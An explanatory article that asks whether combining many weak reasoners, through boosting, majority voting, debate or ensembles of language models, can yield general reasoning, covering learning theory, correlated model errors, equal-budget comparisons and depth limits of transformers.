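# Can Many Weak Learners Combined Produce General Reasoning Ability?

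## What is meant by weak learners, combination and general reasoning

Can many moderately capable reasoners, combined in the right way, solve problems that need a much better one? People have long asked this about juries, committees and crowds. The question is now also a practical one in artificial intelligence, because anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of a model.

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, which are programs that have learned from a great deal of text to predict which piece of text comes next. A model writes an answer by predicting repeatedly. Each prediction usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs, and each of these answers is called a sample. A model may write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called a chain of thought, and researchers measure their length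 in tokens (words or parts of words). An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can act, use tools and read the results. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages or divide a task.

If each of a thousand copies of a model has an independent one per cent chance of solving a hard problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 per cent. This isn't enough to show that the copies can reason well together, because only about ten of the thousand answers will be right, and someone still has to find them. If most of the other 990 copies make the same mistake, a vote will pick that mistake. And if the problem needs an idea that the model never produces, each copy's chance is zero and all thousand will fail.

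### The two senses of "weak learner"

The term "weak learner" has an exact meaning in learning theory, where Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant introduced it in the late 1980s. A learner receives random examples with their correct labels and must produce a rule that sorts new cases into two classes. A strong learner can make its error as low as anyone likes. A weak learner only has to beat a coin flip by some margin γ, called its edge, so its error is at most 1/2 − γ. But it must do this on every distribution of examples, including one made up entirely of the cases hardest for it. Schapire (1990) proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that whatever is weakly learnable in this sense is also strongly learnable, and the technique called boosting is based on this result.

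In loose use, a weak learner is any system of middling ability, such as a model that gets 60 per cent of a test right. Although this model beats a coin flip on the test as a whole, combining many copies of it is not guaranteed to get everything right. If it gets some problems wrong every time, its accuracy is zero when all the weight is on those problems, so the theorem does not apply. The "every distribution" condition matters. Schapire cites Kearns and Valiant's result that, for one class of yes/no functions, a learner can predict slightly better than chance when all inputs are equally likely, but no efficient learner can predict accurately under the same conditions.

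Boosting also trains the learner afresh on reweighted examples, for which somebody has to supply the right answers, whereas a thousand copies of a finished model do no further learning. Schapire credits Kearns with a convincing argument against the obvious shortcut of running the same learner many times and taking a majority vote. Open-ended problems, such as designing an experiment, also have no chance level of one half to beat.

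### Reliability, reach and generality

A group can improve on its members in two ways. It can succeed more often on problems that a member sometimes solves alone (a reliability gain), or it can solve problems that no member solves alone in any feasible number of attempts (a reach gain).

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of a reliability gain. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks scored by hidden tests. A single attempt solved 67.0 per cent of the tasks. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0 per cent, a figure known as the coverage of eight attempts. A selector then chose one of the eight attempts, using further model calls to criticise and compare the candidate repairs without access to the hidden tests. This brought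 the final score to 76.4 per cent. The model could already write correct repairs for the additional tasks, but not reliably on the first attempt.

If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. As k grows, this probability approaches 1 for any q above zero, however small, but it stays at zero when q is zero. Sunkaraneni and colleagues call the zero case a blind spot, and no selector can help with it because there is no correct attempt to select.

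*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a proposal for comparing multi-agent systems fairly, gives a toy example of a reach gain. Three agents each see one of three coin flips, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One agent alone has no useful information, and neither do two who pool what they saw, but all three together can work out the answer with certainty. A lone agent could still guess right half the time, but its chance of answering a hundred such puzzles correctly at once is one in 2^100, which is too small for any feasible number of attempts to overcome.

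This is a real reach gain, but a rather trivial one, because the group has pooled facts and hardly reasoned. One agent who saw all three coins would do just as well. The contested case is the one where every member has the whole problem and still none can solve it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between such members cannot add any information about the answer. The messages can still let the group apply more computation to information that every member already has. Experiments are needed to show whether that ever lets a group solve problems that none of its members can.

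The border between the two gains also depends on how many attempts count as "feasible". A problem that a model solves once in ten million attempts will almost always look like a blind spot after eight attempts, or even eight thousand. Sunkaraneni and colleagues therefore treat the number of problems left unsolved after a limited number of attempts as only an upper limit on the number of true blind spots. Anyone who claims a reach gain should state how many attempts the lone member had.

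General reasoning ability means success on many kinds of open-ended problems, including those with no automatic checker, such as making a medical diagnosis or choosing what to research next. This is a harder requirement than success in software or formal mathematics, where tests and proof checkers can mechanically find the one good answer in a thousand. Without a checker, a judge has to select the answer, though it need not be very good. Suppose it prefers the right answer to a wrong one with probability 1/2 + σ, where σ is the judge's edge. Sunkaraneni and colleagues bound the error of a majority vote over r independent comparisons by a quantity that shrinks as e^(−2rσ²). With σ at 0.05, about 920 comparisons bring the bound for one pair of answers down to 1%. But the comparisons have to be independent, so repeating them won't correct a judge's fixed bias.

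### Ways of combining

The main methods differ enough that success with one is weak evidence for another.

- Voting: each member answers alone and the most common answer wins. A set of predictors whose outputs pass through a fixed rule like this is an ensemble. When the members are samples from one model, the usual name is self-consistency.
- Selecting among attempts: members work alone, and a test, a proof checker or a judging model picks one result.
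- Discussion: members read one another's answers and respond. In the version that Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested, two debaters answer independently and criticise each other, and a further model call settles the final answer.
- Division of labour: a planner splits the problem into steps or subtasks, workers take one each, and another call joins the pieces together. Workers may instead take roles, such as solver, fact-finder and sceptic.
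- Training on pooled output: the work of many models becomes training material for a single new one, which afterwards operates alone.
- Accumulation over time: members leave results behind for later members to build on, as people do in human culture. Richard Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* attributes human dominance over chimpanzees to this process, in which millions of people took part, and not to the intelligence of any single person.

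With most of these methods, the benefit depends on how much the members differ. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this with a formula from survey statistics. If every pair of N members has correlation ρ, the effective team size is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent members who would carry as much information. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand members carry about as much information as two independent ones, and adding more barely helps because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave hard multiple-choice questions to copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, they measured agreement of about 0.97 before the copies had exchanged any messages. Some of that agreement is on right answers, which is no loss, but the rest comes from copies making the same mistakes.

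### Three yardsticks

Whether a group "works" depends on what one compares it with. The most lenient comparison is with its average member. A committee that always defers to its second-best member will usually beat that average, so beating it is little evidence of new ability.

A stricter test compares the group with its best member instead of its average. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) use terms from organisational psychology, calling it weak synergy when a group beats its members' average and strong synergy when it matches or exceeds its best member. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reserve "collective intelligence" for groups that do strictly better than their best individual, and point out that adding members does not guarantee this unless the members exchange information.

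The last comparison is with one agent on an equal budget, meaning as much computation as the whole group uses. Five agents that talk for two rounds make about ten model calls, so comparing them with a single call credits the conversation with any improvement that the other nine calls would have produced without it.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reworks figures from Choi and colleagues (2025) that show how much the verdict on a combination depends on what it is compared with. Across 14 pairings of a model with a test, a single run averaged 0.670 and a debate among five agents averaged 0.715. The agents were copies of the same model, so the average member and the best member were effectively the same, and the debate beat both by about four and a half points. But the debate lost the equal-budget comparison. A plain majority vote over the five agents' opening answers averaged 0.747, about three points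 above the debate, and used strictly less computation because it skipped the discussion.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found similar cases in his audit of nine studies. In 123 paired comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single most-likely answer from one model, but in 53 of them the advantage vanished or reversed once the single model could draw several samples. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes a team that received two to three times the computation of a single agent but only tied with it, with both scoring 0.739.

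The meaning of these results depends on what counts as a single agent and what counts as an equal budget. In the Choi figures, debate lost to voting among agents that didn't communicate, which is also a way of combining a group. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts such votes as single-agent methods, so a loss he reports for a multi-agent system can be a win for voting. He also lists six ways to measure a budget (thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, number of samples and use of outside tools), and two systems can be equal on one but far apart on another. A lone agent may also be unable to use the budget it gets. Tran and Kiela found that single Gemini 2.5 models tended to write out far less visible reasoning than they had been allowed. Where one agent stops making use of more computation, a group may be the only way to use it, and someone who wants the problem solved regardless of the resources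 required may not mind that the group is wasteful.

### Why forecasters care

If quantity can replace quality, strong reasoning will arrive once somebody has the computing power to run enough copies of existing models, and forecasters can focus on chips and electricity. Otherwise, it will require better individual models, which are harder to predict. Copies will exist in either case because, as Ngo's essay notes, whoever trains a capable system has strong incentives to copy it many times to get more work out of it. But even ordinary work has a parallelisation penalty, meaning that N workers in parallel produce less than N times as much as one.

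The usual terms in this debate come from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. The EA Forum defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance across many very general domains far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and qualitatively much more intelligent. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, it can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

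The same notes compare speed with numbers using the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. Bostrom holds that each form could eventually bring about the others, for instance if a large collective did the research that produced a better kind of mind. All three therefore have the same "indirect reach", but they differ in "direct reach", which is what each can do as it stands. A reach gain in reasoning would mean that a collective has some of the direct reach of quality.

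By 2026 the best single models are no longer weak, in the loose sense, on most tests of reasoning, and even the small model in the software experiment solved two thirds of its tasks unaided. The thousand copies may therefore now be copies of something strong. Different problems are hard for a stronger model, but a problem it solves one time in a hundred is still different from one it never solves. A group also won't necessarily make good use of its strongest member. Pappu and colleagues drew their teams from a list that ran from GPT-3.5 Turbo up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and on standard tests the teams fell between 6.3 and 41.1 per cent short of their best member. This is a strict standard, because the best member is whichever model does best on the particular question, but the teams fell short even when the researchers told them which member that was.

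## Theorems on combining weak predictors: boosting and majority voting

Most of the optimism about combining weak reasoners goes back to two mathematical results. Boosting turns a learner that barely beats a coin flip into one that is almost always right, and Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a large enough group of mediocre voters almost always reaches the right answer by majority vote. Both results are proven, but people dispute whether language models meet their assumptions, and mostly they don't.

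### Schapire's proof

Kearns and Valiant defined weak and strong learning without knowing whether the two were different. In *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting*, a class project, Kearns (1988) asked whether there is a hierarchy of achievable accuracy, with some problems on which an efficient learner could always get 51 per cent right but no efficient learner could always get 99 per cent.

Schapire's proof that every weakly learnable problem is also strongly learnable runs the same weak learner three times. The first run uses the examples as they come and produces a rule, h1, with error a. For the second run, he filters the examples so that h1 gets about half of them right, which is no better than a coin flip. The weak learner must beat a coin flip on any mixture of examples, so the rule it now produces, h2, has to pick up something that h1 missed. The third run uses only examples on which h1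 and h2 disagree, and produces h3. The combined rule is a majority vote of the three.

The majority vote's error is at most 3a² − 2a³, which is smaller than a for any a between zero and one half. A majority vote of three independent predictors, each with error probability a, would have exactly this error. Schapire gets the same benefit without assuming independence by controlling which examples each learner trains on.

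The construction can then be applied to its own output. The first level reduces an error of 40 per cent to 35.2 per cent. Three such improved rules, each trained on suitably filtered examples, combine into one with 28.4 per cent error, and further levels reduce the error to 19.7, 10.1, 2.8 and 0.24 per cent. These six levels take up to 3^6 = 729 runs of the weak learner.

### AdaBoost, step by step

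Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced AdaBoost, the version of boosting that people came to use, in 1995. In *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1999) explain it with the example of a gambler who wants a program to predict horse races. He asks an expert, who can't put his whole strategy into words but can offer a rule of thumb when shown a particular set of races, such as betting on the horse that has recently won the most races. The gambler can collect many crude rules by showing the expert different sets of races, but he has to decide which races to show each time and how to combine the rules.

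AdaBoost settles both matters as follows, for m examples with known yes/no answers.

1. Give every example the same weight, 1/m.
2. Train the weak learner on the weighted examples to get a rule. Add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong, and call the total ε.
3. Give the rule a voting weight α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so that more accurate rules count for more.
4. Multiply the weight of each example the rule got wrong by e^α, and of each example it got right by e^(−α). Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
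5. Go back to step 2. After T rounds, the final prediction is the weighted vote of all T rules.

Suppose the first rule gets three of ten examples wrong. Its weighted error is 0.3 and its voting weight is about 0.42. After the update, each missed example weighs about 0.167 and each of the other seven about 0.071. The three missed examples now carry half the total weight, so the first rule would score 50 per cent on the new weighting. This happens after every round, whatever the error was, so there is no point in running the same trained rule again. To beat 50 per cent, the next rule has to get some of the missed examples right. If its weighted error is 0.45, its voting weight will be only 0.10.

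Freund and Schapire proved that if every rule beats chance by at least γ, the final vote after T rounds gets at most a fraction exp(−2γ²T) of the training examples wrong. With an edge of γ = 0.1, about 230 rounds bring the bound down to 1 per cent. With 10,000 training examples, 461 rounds push it below one in 10,000, so no training errors remain. The number of rounds needed grows with 1/γ², so a learner with an edge of 0.01 needs about 23,000 rounds to reach the same 1 per cent.

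The results so far cover only examples whose answers the algorithm has already seen. For new cases, Schapire (2002), in *The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning*, uses the margin, which is the share of voting weight for the correct answer minus the share for the wrong one. Larger margins on the training examples give a better guarantee on new ones. This helps explain why, in early experiments, the error on new cases sometimes kept falling long after the training error had reached zero. Schapire concedes that these guarantees are numerically rather weak. They also apply only to new cases from the same source as the training examples, so a program trained to predict horse races gets no guarantee about football.

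### What boosting needs

AdaBoost needs accurate labels because it uses them in every round to measure each rule's error and to decide which examples to weight more heavily. When an example is mislabeled, good rules keep disagreeing with its label, so its weight keeps growing. Freund and Schapire warn that boosting seems to be especially susceptible to noise.

Requiring an edge over random guessing on every reweighting of the examples is a stronger assumption than it looks. Schapire describes boosting as a game in which one player chooses a weighting of the examples and the other chooses a rule that does well on it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if the second player can always find a rule with error at most 1/2 − γ, then some fixed weighted vote of the available rules gets every training example right, with a margin of at least 2γ. The assumption already guarantees that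 a perfect vote exists on the training examples, and AdaBoost finds it. If every available rule gets the same example wrong, the assumption fails, and no vote with positive weights can get that example right.

In a yes/no task, one can reverse a rule that is reliably wrong to get one that is reliably right, though one again needs labels to know that it is wrong. Reversing an answer doesn't work in open-ended tasks. Someone who learns that a proof is mistaken still has to do nearly all the work of finding a correct one.

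Boosting is awkward to apply even to tasks with a fixed list of answers. The simplest extension of AdaBoost to many classes fails if the weak learner can't get at least 50 per cent right on the hard weightings, far more than the 10 per cent expected by chance with ten possible answers. Other versions split each problem into yes/no questions, such as whether a handwritten digit is a 7. That works for ten digits, but nobody can list all the experiments a scientist might run next and ask about each one.

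Some pieces of reasoning probably meet the conditions for boosting. Checking single steps of school algebra is a plausible case, because each step is right or wrong, labels are easy to get, and one can train a new model on the steps that earlier models misjudged. If the new models kept their edge over random guessing as the examples got harder, boosting would produce an excellent checker, but only of algebra steps. The claim that weak learners make a strong learner concerns accuracy on one well-defined kind of question, and it gives no reason to expect the combination to answer new kinds.

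### The cost of boosting in parallel

AdaBoost trains its rules one after another, which is another difficulty for anyone who hopes to replace a better model with a million simultaneous copies. The weights in each round depend on the mistakes made in previous rounds. Extra machines may speed up the training of each rule, but round 200 can't start until round 199 has finished.

Karbasi and Larsen (2023), in *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, investigated whether a boosting algorithm could use fewer rounds by consulting the weak learner on several weightings at once in each round. AdaBoost consults it on one weighting per round and needs on the order of ln(m)/γ² rounds. They proved that an algorithm with significantly fewer than ln(m)/γ rounds can match AdaBoost's accuracy only by consulting the weak learner exponentially many times per round.

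The proof constructs a weak learner that reveals as little as possible. A set of examples has a slightly smaller set hidden at random inside it, which has a smaller one hidden inside it, and so on. In the first round, the learner returns rules that are correct outside the first hidden set and random inside it. These rules have the required edge over random guessing, but they contain no information about where the next hidden set lies. An algorithm that makes a thousand queries in the same round gets a thousand rules of this kind, and still needs another round to get one layer deeper. Each layer removes roughly a fraction γ of what is still unknown, so with γ = 0.1 it takes around 44 rounds to reduce the unknown part to 1 per cent.

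*The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* (2024) later tightened the limit, raising the minimum to about 1/γ² rounds unless the algorithm makes a number of calls to the weak learner that is exponential in d. Here d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied the weak learner's rules can be. *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2024) then gave an algorithm and a lower limit that almost match. The algorithm cuts the number of rounds by a factor R by making about e^(cdR) calls per round, for some constant c. For illustration, if d = 10 and c were 1, halving the number of rounds would take almost 500 million calls per round, and cutting it to a tenth would take about 10^43.

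These worst-case results rule out a general method that works for every weak learner, but a particular learner may be much easier to boost on a particular problem. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (2026) gives an example involving Freund's related limit on the total number of calls to the weak learner. Its algorithm makes fewer calls than this limit by restricting the functions it has to learn, though each call then involves a bigger problem.

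Some methods of combining predictors do run in parallel. In bagging, each member trains independently on its own random subset of the data. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) gets strong guarantees from a version of bagging. But its members aren't weak learners, since each is the rule that makes the fewest errors on its subset, and combining predictors in parallel is much easier when they are already good.

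### Language models inside a boosting algorithm

In *Language models are weak learners*, Manikandan, Jiang and Kolter (2023) used a language model as a weak learner in the exact sense. They put a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, now a very old model, inside AdaBoost to classify rows of tables. The model first described each row in words, with numbers rendered as "low", "medium" or "high". The researchers then sampled labelled descriptions, favouring the rows with the most weight, and had the model summarise them. Each summary served as a weak rule, which the model used to predict the labels of new rows. If a summary did no better than chance on the weighted training data, they discarded it and made another. Otherwise they gave it a voting weight and increased the weight of the rows it had misclassified.

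Manikandan and colleagues tested this on 18 datasets. Boosted summaries generally did best, followed by single summaries and then a prompt containing about fifteen examples. On some datasets, especially those with very few examples, the method beat XGBoost, a standard boosting program for tables. They changed only what GPT-3 read and never retrained it, which shows that a finished model can serve as the weak learner as long as somebody has the answers and can keep rearranging the examples. Their tables were close to ideal for the theory because every training row had a label and there were only a few possible answers.

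*LLMBOOST* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) combines language models to answer commonsense and arithmetic questions. The models form a chain in which each later model receives the internal activations of the one before it. Each model trains on the correct text, with an added penalty that lowers the probability of the wrong token its predecessor scored highest. To generate an answer, the chain adds the later models' scores for the most likely next tokens to the first model's scores. The paper reports an average improvement of 3.9 per cent over other ways of combining models, with a maximum of 6.6 per cent.

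They also prove that every added model reduces the error. However, the proof assumes that each new model supplies a valid correction of whatever error remains, and whether models can do this on hard problems still needs to be tested. They measured useful but modest gains, far smaller than the fall from 40 per cent error to almost none that the theorem predicts. Other researchers boost language models by choosing which examples the next model trains on, which also requires correct answers.

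More surprisingly, a weaker model can sometimes improve a stronger one. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and a large model checks them, which saves time. Looser versions accept some of the small model's tokens even where the large model would have chosen differently, and in experiments the mixture sometimes gave better answers than the large model alone. *Mentored Decoding* (Tran-Thien and Nock, 2026) uses boosting theory to prove how this can happen. Whether and how much the small model helps depends on the edges of the two models and on how well they complement each other. Tran-Thien and Nock suggest using this as a test for choosing a pair from the many models already available.

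### Condorcet's jury theorem

Majority voting is much less demanding than boosting because the members need no retraining, can all work at once, and can be combined without knowing the right answers beforehand. The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, that probability approaches 0.

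With 101 independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the expected number of correct votes is 60.6, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer vote correctly, which is about two standard deviations below the expected number, so it is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

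When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any single wrong answer. If 30 per cent of voters choose the right answer and the other 70 per cent scatter evenly over seven wrong ones, a large vote will still come out right. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that a large vote can be both confident and wrong only when one particular wrong answer attracts the votes. If no wrong answer ever takes more than half of the wrong votes, then any answer with over half of all the votes must be right. But checking how the wrong votes split requires knowing the right answer, so the best one can do is measure the split on questions with known answers and hope that the pattern carries over.

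### Correlated voters and mixed difficulty

Condorcet's assumption of independence usually fails. For N independent voters, the variance of their average vote is the variance of a single vote divided by N. A correlation of ρ between every pair multiplies that variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, so the effective team size is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). This gives a rough idea of how much correlation weakens majority voting. With ρ = 0.3, a thousand voters have an effective team size of 1000/300.7, or about 3.3.

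But this measures information, and it can mislead about accuracy. For example, a test might consist of two-answer questions, where each voter is right with probability 0.8 on 60 per cent of them and with probability 0.3 on the other 40 per cent. The second group might be trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. The voters are independent given the question.

| Voters | Right on easier questions | Right on harder questions | Right overall |
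|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 63.0% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 60.0% |

One voter scores 60 per cent, like Condorcet's voters above. Five to seven voters score about 63 per cent, and adding more lowers the score. An unlimited number of voters gets every easier question right and every harder one wrong, which brings the score back to 60 per cent. If the test were mostly trick questions, voting would lower the score from the start.

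Across the whole test, the correlation between any two of these voters is 0.25, so the effective team size can never exceed four. At every size, the group's majority vote is less accurate than the 65 to 68 per cent expected of four independent voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Its accuracy also falls as the group grows, whereas the formula suggests it would level off.

The same thing happens with repeated samples from one language model. Each sample is an independent draw, but the samples are heavily correlated across a test because the same questions are hard for the model every time. More samples only identify the model's most likely answer with greater certainty. A vote therefore gives a reliability gain on questions where the right answer is already the most likely one, but no reach gain. On the other questions, it discards right answers that individual samples sometimes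 find.

### Does diversity beat ability?

In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled a group whose members build on each other's work, unlike Condorcet's voters, who only choose between fixed answers. The members search a finite set of solutions, and everyone can see how good each solution is. Each member has their own method for improving a solution and gets stuck when it finds nothing better. They take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.

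In a simple example, a problem has four solutions, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. Anna can get from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, while Ben can only get from 2 to 3. If they start at 1, Anna alone stops at 2 and Ben alone doesn't move, but together they reach 4. This is a reach gain, at least if they can't choose a better starting point, and it doesn't require either of them to have private information. Across the four possible starting points, Anna alone averages 3 and Ben alone averages 2.75. A team of two Annas still averages 3, while Anna and Ben together always reach 4.

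Hong and Page proved a general version, known as "diversity trumps ability". They showed that a random team of some size, drawn from a big enough pool of problem solvers, will outperform a team of the same size made up of the individually best. The theorem requires, among other things, that no member of the pool always finds the best solution alone, and that for every solution short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve it. The result depends mostly on this last condition, because a large enough random team will contain every type of member, and a team with every type can't get stuck short of the best solution. As with boosting, the proof assumes that there are no shared blind spots.

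In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized Hong and Page's theorem as trivial. As the pool of searchers grows, it contains more and more copies of the best type, until the "best" team consists only of those copies. The theorem then compares a team containing every type with a team of identical members. Thompson also showed that the theorem fails as stated, because members may pass two equally good solutions back and forth forever. In the computer simulation Hong and Page used to support their theorem, random teams did slightly better than teams of the best searchers. Thompson thought this showed the value of randomness and had little to do with diversity.

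In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Singer replied that random selection helps because it tends to bring together members with different methods, so diversity still explains the simulation's result. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues were more cautious in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The original simulation used a landscape in which the value of one solution was unrelated to the value of its neighbours, so doing well on one problem was poor evidence of doing well on another. When they made the landscape smoother, skill carried over better and teams of the best performers could win. Some skill carries over in most real fields, so "diversity trumps ability" is too strong as general advice.

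Thompson's complaint about clones is mathematically fair, but a team of clones is less artificial for AI than for people. Someone who runs a thousand copies of the best available model has roughly the team that loses in the theorem. Replacing some of the copies with other models would help if those models could make progress where the best one gets stuck.

### How far language models share their errors

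Different models fail on the same questions more often than they would if their errors were independent. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, one would expect only about three such questions, even if each model missed four questions in five.

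The models also tended to choose the same wrong answer, so this result may not simply mean that some questions are very hard. On the questions with nine wrong options, if the models had chosen among those options at random, about 23 per cent would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was spread fairly evenly between that level and 100 per cent. A mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern, so some of the 160 may not be real errors. The real ones are the worst kind for a majority vote, because the models agree on one wrong answer.

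These models are old now, but recent measurements suggest that better models have more mistakes in common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten language models acting as judges of other systems' answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 4.8. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, even when they came from different companies.

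Shared errors can also change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored shared errors. The best voting method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a smaller group does. They therefore recommend choosing the method on examples with trusted answers, which means collecting labels that voting seemed to make unnecessary.

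*JuryProbe* (2026) measured more narrowly how often judges without access to reference material miss the same false claims. The correlations were 0.402 and 0.368 for the two main families of false claims. In another family the correlation was 0.263, but the judges jointly passed a false claim only 0.3 per cent of the time. A high correlation does little damage when errors are rare, but when they are common, agreement is weak evidence of truth. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026) for the general point that consensus is not verification.

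A correlation of 0.2 or 0.4 is still far lower than the roughly 0.97 that Bertalanič and Fortuna found among copies of one model, though the measures aren't identical. They fitted a scaling law to teams of debating agents, and of the changes they tried, only mixing different model families raised the maximum effective team size.

The best evidence for mixed groups comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which compared ways of picking the best of twelve candidate answers per problem from one strong model, Qwen3-235B. Consensus across a panel of different models beat a vote among the twelve answers on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.5 and 20 percentage points. It also beat a single model acting as verifier. *LLMs as a Jury* attributes the advantage to the different models sharing fewer errors. A formula based on measured accuracy and shared errors predicted the panel's accuracy to within about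 three percentage points on average. The formula includes a floor of shared errors that the panel cannot get below. Because Qwen3-235B wrote all the candidates, the other models could only help choose among answers it had already found.

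## Results from computation theory: many short computations and one long one

Boosting and majority voting deal with errors. A group can also fail because none of its members works for long enough, even if they never make a mistake. Some problems need many steps in a row, and computer scientists have partly worked out when many short computations can replace one long one.

### Serial and parallel work

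In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) explain the difference with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many of the blanks don't depend on each other, so several people can fill them in at once. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others, so extra people mostly have to wait. Adding people therefore speeds up a pile of easy puzzles much more than one hard puzzle, even when the total work is the same.

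Pointer chasing is a simpler example. A table has a million numbered rows, and each row contains the number of another row. The task is to start at row 1, follow these numbers from row to row, and find the row reached after 1,024 moves. One person needs 1,024 lookups to do this. If a million people start from row 1 and each has time for only ten lookups, they all end up on the same row, 1,014 moves short, so a vote among them doesn't help.

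### Why a vote adds almost no depth

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the input through a stack of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, and one pass through the stack produces one token. The number of layers is the same for short and long questions, so a single pass allows only a fixed number of steps in a row.

Theorists compare such a pass with a circuit made of simple gates that compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority. Constant-depth threshold circuits (TC0) have a fixed number of layers however long the input is, and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that multiplication, division and sorting are all in TC0. But TC0 probably doesn't include general state tracking, such as working out which of five balls is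 in which bin after a long series of swaps.

A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Let Me Think!* (2025) that voting over many passes doesn't change this. A thousand passes run in parallel form a wider circuit of the same depth, and counting the votes takes one more majority gate on top. Random sampling doesn't help either, because a circuit can have suitable random choices built in. The result holds as long as the number of voters grows at most polynomially with the input's length and each voter writes at most a fixed number of tokens.

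A chain of thought gets past the limit because the model reads what it has written before it writes the next token. Writing a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes in a row, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that adding a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length helps little, while a number proportional to the length itself adds real power on serial problems. If the number of steps can be polynomial, meaning that it grows as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, a class called P. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even a small increase in the permitted number of steps lets the model solve new problems.

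### One long chain against many short ones

Mirtaheri and colleagues study a task in which a model must decide which of two destinations in a network is connected to a given starting point. The network consists of two separate pieces with the same shape, each containing one destination, and the model gets a list of all the connections in random order. A model with a long enough chain of thought can always solve this by exploring outwards from the start. For some networks, however, a majority vote among chains of fixed length does barely better than chance, even if the number of chains grows as a power of the network's size.

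This doesn't yet show that a long chain is worth exponentially many short ones, as the paper's subtitle claims. To show that, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model of reasoning in which each step reveals the neighbours of one point. If each piece of the network is a path of 100 points, a chain of 99 steps can walk from one end to the other and is always right. A chain of 49 steps or fewer has exactly a one-half chance of being right, so a vote among many such chains does no better than a single one.

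The exponential result concerns a network with d junctions in a row. At each junction, the path splits into two routes, of lengths l and 2l, and nothing marks the shorter one. When d is large, a chain of slightly more than 2ld steps almost always reaches the end. A chain of slightly less than 1.5ld steps, which is still about three quarters as long, almost always ends in a guess. The number of these shorter chains needed for a vote to be right two thirds of the time grows exponentially with d.

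Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that real transformers follow the simplified model, but their experiments fit it well. They trained small transformers on networks with five junctions and some dead ends. A model trained on systematic searches, including wrong turns, solved every case. A model trained only on shortest paths solved none, which is about what random choices at every junction would achieve, since they find the shortest path one time in 768. Open models with 32 billion parameters needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, and voting helped little until then. Once the chains were long enough, adding more chains was more efficient than lengthening them.

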